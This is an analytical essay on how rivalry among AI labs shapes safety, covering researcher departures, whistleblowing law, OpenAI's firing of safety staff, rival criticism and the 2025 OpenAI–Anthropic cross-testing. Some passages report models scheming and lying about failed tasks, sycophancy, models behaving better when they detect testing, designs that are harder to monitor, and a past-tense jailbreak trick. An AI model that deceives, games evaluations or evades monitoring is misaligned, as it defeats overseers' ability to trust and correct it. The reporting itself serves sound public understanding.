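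Public farewells are biased evidence of why researchers leave, since few people announce that they left for money, and those who may want to return have reason to be polite. Where researchers go is better evidence. Meta attracted nearly as many people leaving DeepMind as Anthropic did, although Meta scored half as high in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety index. If safety practices strongly influenced where researchers went, they should have clearly preferred Anthropic. A minority may still care a great deal about safety, and a few senior people can matter more than hundreds of others. But the pattern suggests that a lab with weak safeguards can still recruit if it pays enough.

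### Whether researchers have changed company policy

The clearest evidence that employees influenced an OpenAI executive concerns a political donation. In 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The PAC supports candidates who favor the AI industry, and it said the couple would give another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026. The money had not arrived by the end of June, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

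Employees objected that OpenAI's leadership was trying to block AI regulation, and in May they questioned Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, about the super PAC. On June 1 OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that Brockman had acted in a personal capacity and that no outside political group spoke for the company. Ten days later Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here" and that he had no plans to donate more "at this time".

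Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, credits the employees with the reversal. The Slack message supports this, since Brockman wrote it months before the decision became public and cited the effect on staff as a concern. But the second donation was already late when employees questioned Lehane, and Brockman said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending, so he may have had doubts of his own. Public criticism was also growing at the time.

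Rivalry between labs played at most an indirect role. Brockman mentioned distraction in his message, not resignations, and the employees had other ways to apply pressure. In July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for an opposing super PAC. Their value to competitors probably made their complaints harder to ignore, but their value to OpenAI would have had the same effect. The reversal also did little to weaken Leading the Future, which had $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

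Researchers also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting state regulation to working with lawmakers. The company's position did change. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) urged California's governor to avoid state rules that duplicated or conflicted with those of other governments. The following spring, it backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that experts told Fortune (2026) was markedly weak on companies' liability for catastrophes. By September 2026, it supported a different Illinois bill, SB 315, and four more in California, including one on standards for AI auditors.

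OpenAI gave its own reason. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that the company had reconsidered some of these bills because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. A spokesperson told Curi that there was a lot of debate inside OpenAI, but that what it saw in its own technology ultimately drove its policy. There are two further explanations:

- **An accident.** The month after it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Constantin writes that OpenAI had opposed the law, whereas Lehane lists it among those the company has supported.
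- **A lobbying plan.** Lehane told Politico that with Congress deadlocked, OpenAI wanted several large states to pass matching safety laws that would add up to a national standard. A company that expects regulation can gain by helping to write it, whatever its researchers think.

All of these causes operated during the same few months, and no published document shows how much weight OpenAI's managers gave to each. The researchers have reason to overstate their influence, and the company to understate it. Some support for the researchers' influence comes from a source close to the Trump administration who disliked the result and told Curi that OpenAI no longer led on policy and that its researchers had "neutered" it. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner.

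It is therefore reasonable to think that staff influenced the change, but the case that OpenAI feared losing them to a rival is much weaker. OpenAI also showed that it was prepared to lose some researchers when it fired three members of its safety staff in October.

### The board crisis of November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI employees' threat to quit worked against a check on the lab, its board. The board belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company, and it had a duty to put OpenAI's mission ahead of investors' profits. It fired Sam Altman as chief executive for not being "consistently candid", and Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned in protest. On November 20, employees threatened to quit unless the directors resigned, according to The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge*.

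Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, offered a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted to leave. Fortune (2023) concluded that the threat of a brain drain ended the board's attempt to remove Altman, and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had forced the board to give in. Altman returned within days. Directors with backgrounds in technology and business then replaced most of those who had fired him, according to Fortune (2024), and Sutskever, who had sided against Altman, lost his board seat.

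An outside employer changed what OpenAI did, but it constrained OpenAI's conduct only if firing Altman was a harmful mistake that the staff corrected. Supporters of that view can cite the board's brief public explanation and Sutskever's quick statement that he deeply regretted his part. The opposing view is that the directors were doing their job, and that employees whose stock would lose value if the company collapsed were poor judges of whether its chief executive was trustworthy. Either way, the board lost much of its power over the chief executive, since later directors would know that removing him could drive the staff to leave.

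Employees who threaten to quit alone usually risk losing their jobs and achieving nothing. Microsoft solved this problem by guaranteeing everyone a job. Each person could sign knowing that colleagues could come too, and the board had to consider that the company might lose all its staff. Leike and Sutskever, by contrast, left for different employers six months later, and a company can replace people who leave a few at a time.

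When Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's employees, it didn't have to worry that they would push for slower releases, because they wanted to keep doing the work they were already doing. A competitor would be unlikely to make the same offer to hundreds of researchers who had walked out to demand slower releases, because they might soon demand the same of their new employer. Threats of mass departure are therefore more credible when staff want to remove an obstacle to their work than when they want to add one. An unusually cautious lab might hire such researchers, but it would need the money and computing power to absorb a competitor's staff at once.

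### The know-how that people take with them

Recruits can also speed up the lab they join. Noam Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most of its competitors. Google paid more than $2 billion to bring him and part of his startup's team back, and in June 2026 he left for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, announced he was moving to Anthropic. Two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed him.

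Researchers who change labs can help their new employer without taking any documents. If a lab has spent three months learning that a training method does not work, a former employee can save a competitor those months by choosing a different method. The law distinguishes this kind of general experience from trade secrets, but the distinction is difficult to enforce. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and Apple is suing the company, alleging that it used internal Apple codenames to get confidential information from job candidates.

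The spread of know-how could make a race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. With enmity at 1 and every team's strength public, a leader ahead by 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.4. If a rival hires enough of the leader's people to halve the lead, that level falls to 0.2. The real effect is unknown, because the labs also learn from published papers and from studying one another's products.

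DeepMind's attempt to protect its lead may have driven researchers to competitors. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its reviews of research papers and could delay some sensitive ones for six months to keep competitors from benefiting. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Fortune that the lab's hiring figures worsened at about the same time. If the rules did drive researchers away, DeepMind may have lost more through their departure than it would have by publishing the papers. But DeepMind also shifted toward Gemini in the same period, so the timing doesn't show which change was responsible.

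Competition for staff can also remove a competitor. The former OpenAI researcher who spoke to Kahn and Goldman suggested that OpenAI saw a chance to damage Thinking Machines' fundraising by hiring its founders, since investors dislike it when a founding team leaves. Lilian Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, and The Information reported that she, too, was returning to OpenAI. If large labs can dismantle small ones this way, hiring helps them keep their position.

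Some of the knowledge that researchers carry between labs improves safety. Leike and Schulman took their experience of alignment research to Anthropic, and a lab that hires from a competitor learns something about how that competitor tests its models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hold back together only if each would notice the other breaking away, and contact with former colleagues may help them notice. A lab can also learn from these contacts that a competitor is about to launch, which gives it a reason to hurry. Non-competes slow all of these effects, so they protect the leader's head start, but they also restrict its employees' freedom to leave.

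Researchers may not keep their bargaining power for long. Some told Axios they feared it would shrink as AI systems took over more of the work of developing new models. Weng reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on that kind of automation. If it succeeds, labs will depend less on researchers, and threats to quit will carry less weight.

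## Whistleblowing and open dissent by employees

Some researchers who object to their lab's actions blow the whistle, which means disclosing wrongdoing or danger to the authorities or the public. Others criticize their employer openly while they still work there, or resign and explain why in public.

Rival labs could make whistleblowing and open dissent easier. A rival can hire the critic, and a complaint is more persuasive if another company already runs the test that the critic's own lab skips. Rivals also understand technical complaints and have a motive to repeat them. Disclosure would in turn help rivals check one another, since they see little of each other's internal work.

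### The disputes of 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose stock they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention that the agreement existed. Vox revealed the terms on May 17. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit in April, had refused to sign and said the stock he stood to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned stock. Within a week the company released most former employees from the promise.

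Competition for staff gave OpenAI a reason to act quickly, because recruits comparing offers value stock less if the company can take it back. But no published document shows that its managers considered this, and the bad press alone gave the company enough reason to do so.

In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic had also routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements, though it had never tied them to earned stock. He said Anthropic had been removing the terms since June 1 and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. OpenAI had given up its own terms little more than a week before that date, so Anthropic was probably following its rival. McCandlish, who was replying to a forum user's accusation, did not credit OpenAI's reversal. He said the terms conflicted with Anthropic's mission.

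Jan Leike published his criticism of OpenAI on the same day as Vox's report. According to Fortune (2024), he wrote that he had disagreed with its leaders about their priorities for some time, until they reached a breaking point. Eleven days later he announced that he was joining Anthropic, where he could continue the same research. This is the clearest case of a rival making dissent easier. OpenAI dissolved his team, then set up a Safety and Security Committee that at first included Altman. In September Altman left the committee, which became independent of management. By then OpenAI had lost many more safety researchers and faced questions from senators, so Leike's resignation was only one of several pressures.

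In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, whereas many dangers of AI broke no law. They asked companies to:

- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism of a company over risks;
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organization;
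- support a culture of open criticism;
- not punish employees who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Because the signers came from more than one lab, readers could not dismiss the letter as a grievance against a single employer. But all four signers who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. They could probably have found work at a competitor, but evidently that did not make them feel safe enough to sign publicly.

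### What the law protects

California has since turned part of the letter's second request into law. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger or making rules that prevent such reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

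The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so a researcher who trains models might not qualify. They apply to reports made to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to act, but not to social media posts, interviews or conversations with a rival. They omit the fourth request in the 2024 letter, protection for employees who go public as a last resort. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or breach of regulations to the government, but not one who reports a danger that is legal.

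British law is broader in this respect, which matters for DeepMind's staff in London. It protects employees who report a danger to someone's health or safety, whatever their job, and in limited circumstances it protects disclosures to the press.

US federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company went public in the fall. The protection would help a researcher who believed a lab had lied to investors about its safety testing, but not one who believed the lab's plan was dangerous but honestly described.

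The bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill much of this gap. It would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger from AI to the government or within their company, even if no law had been broken. Companies could not make employees waive this protection. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

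### Jacob Coxon's resignation

By 2026, public resignations were common. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports two in one week in February. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", and the OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned in a New York Times essay. Sharma did not give a specific reason for leaving.

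Jacob Coxon's resignation in September reached a much larger audience. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. On September 8 he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He said he was leaving the industry. More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

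Coxon's argument was mostly about rivalry. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he argued that researchers at both labs can see the dangers but carry on because they think a competitor will move faster if they stop. Coxon thought private companies should not make this decision on their own.

Coxon, whom Axios called a whistleblower, revealed no specific wrongdoing. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he worried about what competitive pressure would lead it to do later. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI", which could help justify pushing ahead. His account of Anthropic's culture is based on only four months there, but few people had seen both companies from the inside.

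His finances make him more credible than most people who resign in public. He left two months before any of his Anthropic stock would have vested. He still owned OpenAI stock, so in principle he could have gained by damaging Anthropic, but he accused OpenAI just as harshly.

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Curi reports that several of Coxon's former colleagues endorsed his concerns. Such open criticism from current staff would be unusual in most industries. Hubinger still held the same job in late November. Anthropic competes for recruits partly on its reputation for caution and candor, so punishing Hubinger would have hurt its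 recruiting. But Anthropic might have tolerated the remarks even without that competition, since its leaders often talk about the risk of catastrophe.

Politicians responded faster than the labs. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), the letter united three senators with very different views of AI behind one federal safety bill. New York's City Council, which was considering its own package of AI bills, invited Coxon to testify at an October 5 hearing with company representatives, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Amodei called for the industry to slow down in an essay that month, but he had been concerned about the race for years, and the labs' accidents that summer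 had given him other reasons.

### The October firings at OpenAI

On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Jasmine Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

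OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information, violating its policies and breaking its trust. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details. It also said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

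The three responded on October 8 with an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. Between the letter and their posts on X, each gave a different account:

- **Korbak** said that OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and that the company was still writing its rules for the investigation while he did it.
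- **Wang** said that OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email. The company had given her this access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it, without success. She opened one sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
- **Balesni** had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. He said that senior leaders knew of the work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

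In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking information for a September 1 article in The Information that raised concerns about whether people could monitor OpenAI's Astra model. They say they had also heard rumors about a shared board-level memo, and that nobody at OpenAI had ever asked them about it.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute. Wang's account contains details that OpenAI could check against its IT records, and the company has not publicly contradicted them. But an employer may have good reasons not to publish an investigation's findings, especially if they concern confidential technology. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose technical secrets, but said the kind of information these three had allegedly mishandled mattered a great deal, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相*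 (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

SB 53 would probably not have protected most of what the three describe, because talking to METR or to another company is not a report to the government or to a manager. They might have a claim if they could show that OpenAI fired them for warning their managers of a catastrophic danger, but the letter does not allege a specific warning of that kind.

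Rivals had a clear opportunity to help. All three had the experience that other labs look for, and Korbak had worked on Anthropic's models before he joined OpenAI. But the letter does not mention a new job for any of them, or support from another lab. The accusation may have made them harder to hire, because a competitor that took them on would risk a trade-secrets lawsuit and might worry about its own secrets. The three instead asked OpenAI to keep its September promise of giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, set clear rules for working with them, and stop developing models that are harder to monitor.

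### Robinson's essay and the November interviews

Two days after news of the firings, David Robinson announced in The Atlantic that he had resigned from OpenAI. In three and a half years there, he had led the writing of its current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for twelve major launches. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI succeeded through trial and error, and that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" whose scale grows as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. Robinson had been recruiting an editor for his team on September 10, so he seems to have decided quickly to leave. No reports link his resignation to the firings.

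Robinson's essay was more specific than Coxon's posts. He described a later failure in which OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm about a model but did not shut it down. A person stopped the training run two and a half hours later. He also wrote that he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or nuclear reactors from melting down. These details come from 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a long summary on a Chinese financial news site.

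Robinson drew his comparison from aviation and nuclear power, where engineers build in several layers of protection so that one mistake cannot cause a disaster. He mentioned Anthropic only as another company whose safeguards had failed, after it switched some of them off by mistake. He concluded that the pressure for safety would have to come from outside the companies. This counts against the idea that rivals give critics a standard to point to, because if the best-known alternative has had similar accidents, critics have to look to another industry for a better example.

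Criticism continued after the firings, but more of it was anonymous. On November 24 Axios published an article based on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* summarizes it. Staff at both companies were worried mainly about unreleased models, which are usually more capable than the ones the public can use. Some thought people could keep control of even much stronger systems, while others wanted to pause training immediately. Staff also accused managers of putting the race ahead of safety. One of their main concerns was that models can tell when they are being tested and behave better as a result. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam had warned about this under his own name in September.

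Through these interviews, competitors and the public learned about debates inside both labs that no safety report describes. Because the sources spoke anonymously, readers can't tell how many researchers share each view, or whether the most alarmed were the most willing to talk.

### What the companies promise their staff

Nearly half of the questions in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 company survey, 16 of 34, concerned whistleblowing policies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta answered the survey, and xAI did not. The index's grade for governance and accountability covers each company's legal structure as well as its protection of whistleblowers:

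| Company | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B |
| OpenAI | C |
| Google DeepMind | C- |
| Meta | D+ |
| xAI | F |

The Future of Life Institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable in quality, but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. In the best-known dispute of this kind, Meta persuaded an arbitrator in 2025 to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, from promoting a memoir critical of the company. She was not an AI researcher, but her treatment may discourage AI researchers at Meta from speaking out.

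According to the previous summer's index, only OpenAI, of seven companies, had published its full whistleblowing policy, and it did so after the press exposed its non-disparagement terms. Publishing such a policy takes little effort, so if labs competed for recruits on how well they protect critics, the other six should have copied OpenAI within months. They had not, so recruits probably weren't asking for it. The grades in the 2026 index predate the firings at OpenAI.

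### Whether rivals make it safer to speak

Labs tend to be most secretive where competition is fiercest, because they have the most reason to guard techniques that give them a lead. New techniques are also the most likely to bring unfamiliar dangers. Anthropic cited competitors when it cut evidence from its August risk report, and DeepMind did the same when it began to delay some research papers. Labs would keep some secrets even without rivals, since hackers and foreign governments want them too. But competition adds secrecy rules that critics might break, which gives a lab more grounds for firing them. Even if the grounds are genuine, colleagues cannot be sure that the criticism played no part in the firing.

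A critic's disclosures may also help a competitor, and the dispute over Astra is an example. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read this text for signs of misbehavior. How well this works, which researchers call chain-of-thought monitorability, depends on how a model is built and trained. From the article in The Information, the public learned that Astra might be harder to monitor, and other labs learned that OpenAI might have gained something from a less monitorable design. Korbak and colleagues say that the leak undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits. If other labs copy the design, a disclosure meant as a warning will have made hard-to-monitor models more common.

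Suppose a researcher at one lab discovers that a new training method makes a model more capable but leaves its reasoning unreadable. Her options, assuming that her job is covered by SB 53 and the danger is serious enough, look like this:

| Whom she tells | Does SB 53 protect her? | Could competitors learn the method? |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager, or a safety colleague with power to act | Yes | No |
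| The state attorney general or a federal agency | Yes | Unlikely |
| An outside evaluator such as METR | No | Only if the evaluator reveals it |
| A journalist or the public | No | Yes |
| Researchers at a rival lab | No | Yes |

The law best protects an employee who reports through channels that don't involve rival labs. She could warn the public in general terms, as Coxon did, without revealing the method or breaking many rules, but that would give her employer nothing specific to fix and competitors nothing to check against their own models. The more useful her warning is to other labs, the greater her risk of dismissal or a lawsuit.

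Moving to a rival is also less useful to critics than it was in 2024. Leike thought OpenAI had its priorities wrong and Anthropic's were better, so he could act on his criticism by changing employers. Coxon had already made the same move and concluded that both companies were part of the problem, and changing labs does little for a critic who objects to the race itself.

Outside evaluators can avoid some of these difficulties by studying a lab's confidential evidence and publishing their conclusions without revealing its methods, as METR did in August with its report on the Hugging Face break-in. But evaluators depend on employees who will answer their questions freely. Whatever OpenAI's reasons for firing Korbak, his former colleagues know that he was the company's main technical contact with METR and that he says he was fired over how he talked to the evaluator.

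## Criticism, lawsuits and lobbying by rival companies

A company risks much less by criticizing a competitor than an employee does by criticizing an employer, who can fire them. The company may even gain customers if people believe the complaint. It can also sue, write to regulators, or support a law that its competitor opposes.

### The missing safety report for Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, the report on a model's safety tests that other leading labs usually publish (Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible. He added that he had hesitated to say so because he worked for a competitor. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the decision "reckless". He admitted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also had problems with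 their releases, but said they at least tested their models and wrote up the results.

An adviser to xAI replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not published the results. On August 20, six weeks after releasing Grok 4, it published a short model card with some of the results. It released Grok 4.1 that November and published the model card the same day.

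xAI therefore did what its critics had asked, but it had other reasons to act. At the end of July it had signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, and it published a revised safety framework on the same day as the card, so it may have been preparing both for some time. Journalists and nonprofits had also complained. Rivals probably had more influence through their own habits than through Barak's and Marks's posts. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not usually published such reports, few people would have noticed that one was missing.

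The change was limited. In the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), xAI reported that it had commissioned outside tests of its model, but it did not name the testers, so nobody could ask them what they had found. By July 2026 xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh in the institute's ranking, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Publishing a model card takes a company little effort, but criticism from rivals did not lead xAI to build a safety team, and the institute's reviewers later looked for one and could not find it.

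### Musk's complaint about the stock market listings

In September 2026, at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, Musk mocked OpenAI and Anthropic for warning of a 10% chance that AI would destroy humanity while asking investors how many shares they wanted. Anthropic was then seeking to raise as much as $100 billion by going public, 凤凰网 reported. Musk said people should believe the companies' warnings and repeated his July proposal for competitors, including the leading Chinese labs, to test each other's models before release.

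Neither company appears to have changed its plans because of Musk's criticism. Anthropic kept preparing its share sale. Altman had already said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, partly for safety reasons. Musk pointed out a contradiction but named no safeguard that either company should add, so it is hard to say what a response would have looked like. His proposal for testing was more useful, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already tried a version of it.

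### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on models that the other had already released. Each relaxed some of the filters around its models so that they would not interfere, and both published their results on August 27. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models, including o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering. These were its main results:

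| Test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a secret | Hostile prompts tried to extract a password from the model's hidden instructions | Both Claude models and o3 had perfect scores |
| Jailbreaks, or tricks that get a model to break its rules | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, mostly because of grading errors |
| Factual questions without web access | Short questions, with "I don't know" allowed | Claude declined to answer as many as 70%; o3 and o4-mini answered far more and made more mistakes |
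| Scheming, such as lying about a failed task | 13 invented situations, each run 100 times | Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, with almost no difference between the two companies |

These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the companies. OpenAI had designed almost all the scheming situations to trip up its own smaller models, so Claude may have weaknesses that those situations did not expose. The most common successful trick against Claude was to put a harmful request in the past tense, such as by asking how people used to do something.

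Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for willingness to help with misuse, among other things. It was most concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Every model except o3, including Anthropic's own, was sycophantic to some degree, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them too readily (Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*).

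OpenAI did not name any safeguard it had changed because of Anthropic's tests. It wrote that the problems Anthropic found matched its existing priorities, and that GPT-5 had already improved on several of them. GPT-5 came out three weeks before the results were published, and OpenAI would have done most of the work on it before seeing them. There is no published sign that Anthropic changed a model in response either.

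When OpenAI's staff read through the jailbreak results from the exercise, they found that their automated grader often marked polite refusals as failures. In one case, a landlord asked how to turn away old and disabled tenants without saying so, and Opus 4 answered with a list of lawful criteria, such as credit history. The grader marked this as a successful jailbreak. These errors affected every model but were more common with Claude's answers. A lab that tests only its own models could easily miss a flaw like this, because its grader is adapted to the way they refuse.

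### Why the companies have not repeated the exercise

When the results came out, OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba called for more such tests, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. Anthropic had already cut off OpenAI's access to Claude at the start of that August, accusing OpenAI's engineers of breaking its terms of service, but it said that access for safety tests could continue.

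In 2026, lawyers for OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a binding agreement to test each other's models regularly. Under the proposed terms, each company would have had access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, which summarizes reporting by The Information. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the talks reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned them for reasons that are not public.

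Ehsan suggests two obstacles. The first is distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. This seems a weak explanation, because the agreement covered only models that were already on sale, and a company could try to get their answers as an ordinary customer. The second is liability. If a rival warns a lab in writing about a danger and the lab carries on, a victim's lawyers can use the warning in court. Musk sees this as an advantage, since the prospect of "enormous" damages would make a lab take the warning seriously. But the same prospect gives a lab a reason to avoid the risk by staying out of such an agreement. Ehsan concludes that testing by rivals will probably have to be compulsory.

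Even a signed agreement would have done little to delay a dangerous release, because the rival would have seen each model only after the public did, though it could still have led to fixes after release. Since the talks failed, the labs have discussed wider cooperation. In September OpenAI said it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026)).

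### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024. He dropped that case in June and filed a federal one in August. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and he accused Altman and Brockman of turning the charity into a business without his knowledge. He asked the court to stop the company's restructuring, and later sought as much as $134 billion.

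OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's lawsuit was a tactic to slow down a competitor, since he owned xAI, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. Musk denied it. After a trial in the spring of 2026, a nine-person jury took two hours to decide that he had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding on May 18 (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jurors answered only the questions about timing, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). The judge thought substantial evidence supported the jury's finding, which will make an appeal difficult.

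Musk lost in court, but OpenAI changed its plan during the case. In December 2024 it proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, with the nonprofit giving up control in return for shares. In May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in a court filing that the restructuring that closed in October 2025 was "substantially different" from the one Musk had tried to block.

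### Who changed OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of Delaware and California deserve most of the credit for the limits on OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI was a Delaware charity with its headquarters and assets in California, so both could oppose the plan. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had changed the plan after talks with their offices and with civic leaders. The final terms also reflect what the attorneys general wanted. The nonprofit appoints the directors of the business, who must put the mission ahead of shareholders' profits on safety questions.

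Former employees and charities gave the attorneys general arguments for insisting that OpenAI's nonprofit stay in control. A coalition of California charities had argued for months that the public could lose assets worth billions of dollars. In April 2025 a group that included former OpenAI staff and several Nobel laureates published a letter urging the attorneys general to protect the nonprofit's control. About two weeks later, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep it.

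Meta played a small part in opposing OpenAI's restructuring. In December 2024 it wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asking him to block the plan. It argued that OpenAI should not be able to build up assets as a charity and then use them to enrich investors, and that other startups might do the same. Bonta's office had already begun asking OpenAI about the plan, and none of the final terms can be traced to Meta's letter. The letter probably helped to show that the objections did not come only from Musk, but charities showed that more convincingly.

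Musk's part is harder to measure. In March 2025 the court refused to halt the restructuring but offered him an early trial. The uncertainty gave OpenAI a reason to settle on a plan that officials would defend. OpenAI rejected his group's $97.4 billion offer for the nonprofit's assets, but the offer made it harder to argue that they were worth much less. The lawsuit also made public many of the founders' emails, which help outsiders judge how OpenAI made its decisions.

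Musk's involvement also hurt other critics. Bonta's office declined to join his lawsuit because it did not see how the case served the public. Later in 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had opposed its restructuring, asking about any links to Musk. The nonprofits said OpenAI was trying to intimidate them. Without a competitor's lawsuit, OpenAI would have had a weaker excuse for these demands.

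Even without Musk and Meta, the attorneys general would have had to review the plan, and the charities and former staff would have objected. OpenAI would therefore probably have kept the nonprofit in control, though perhaps later or on slightly different terms.

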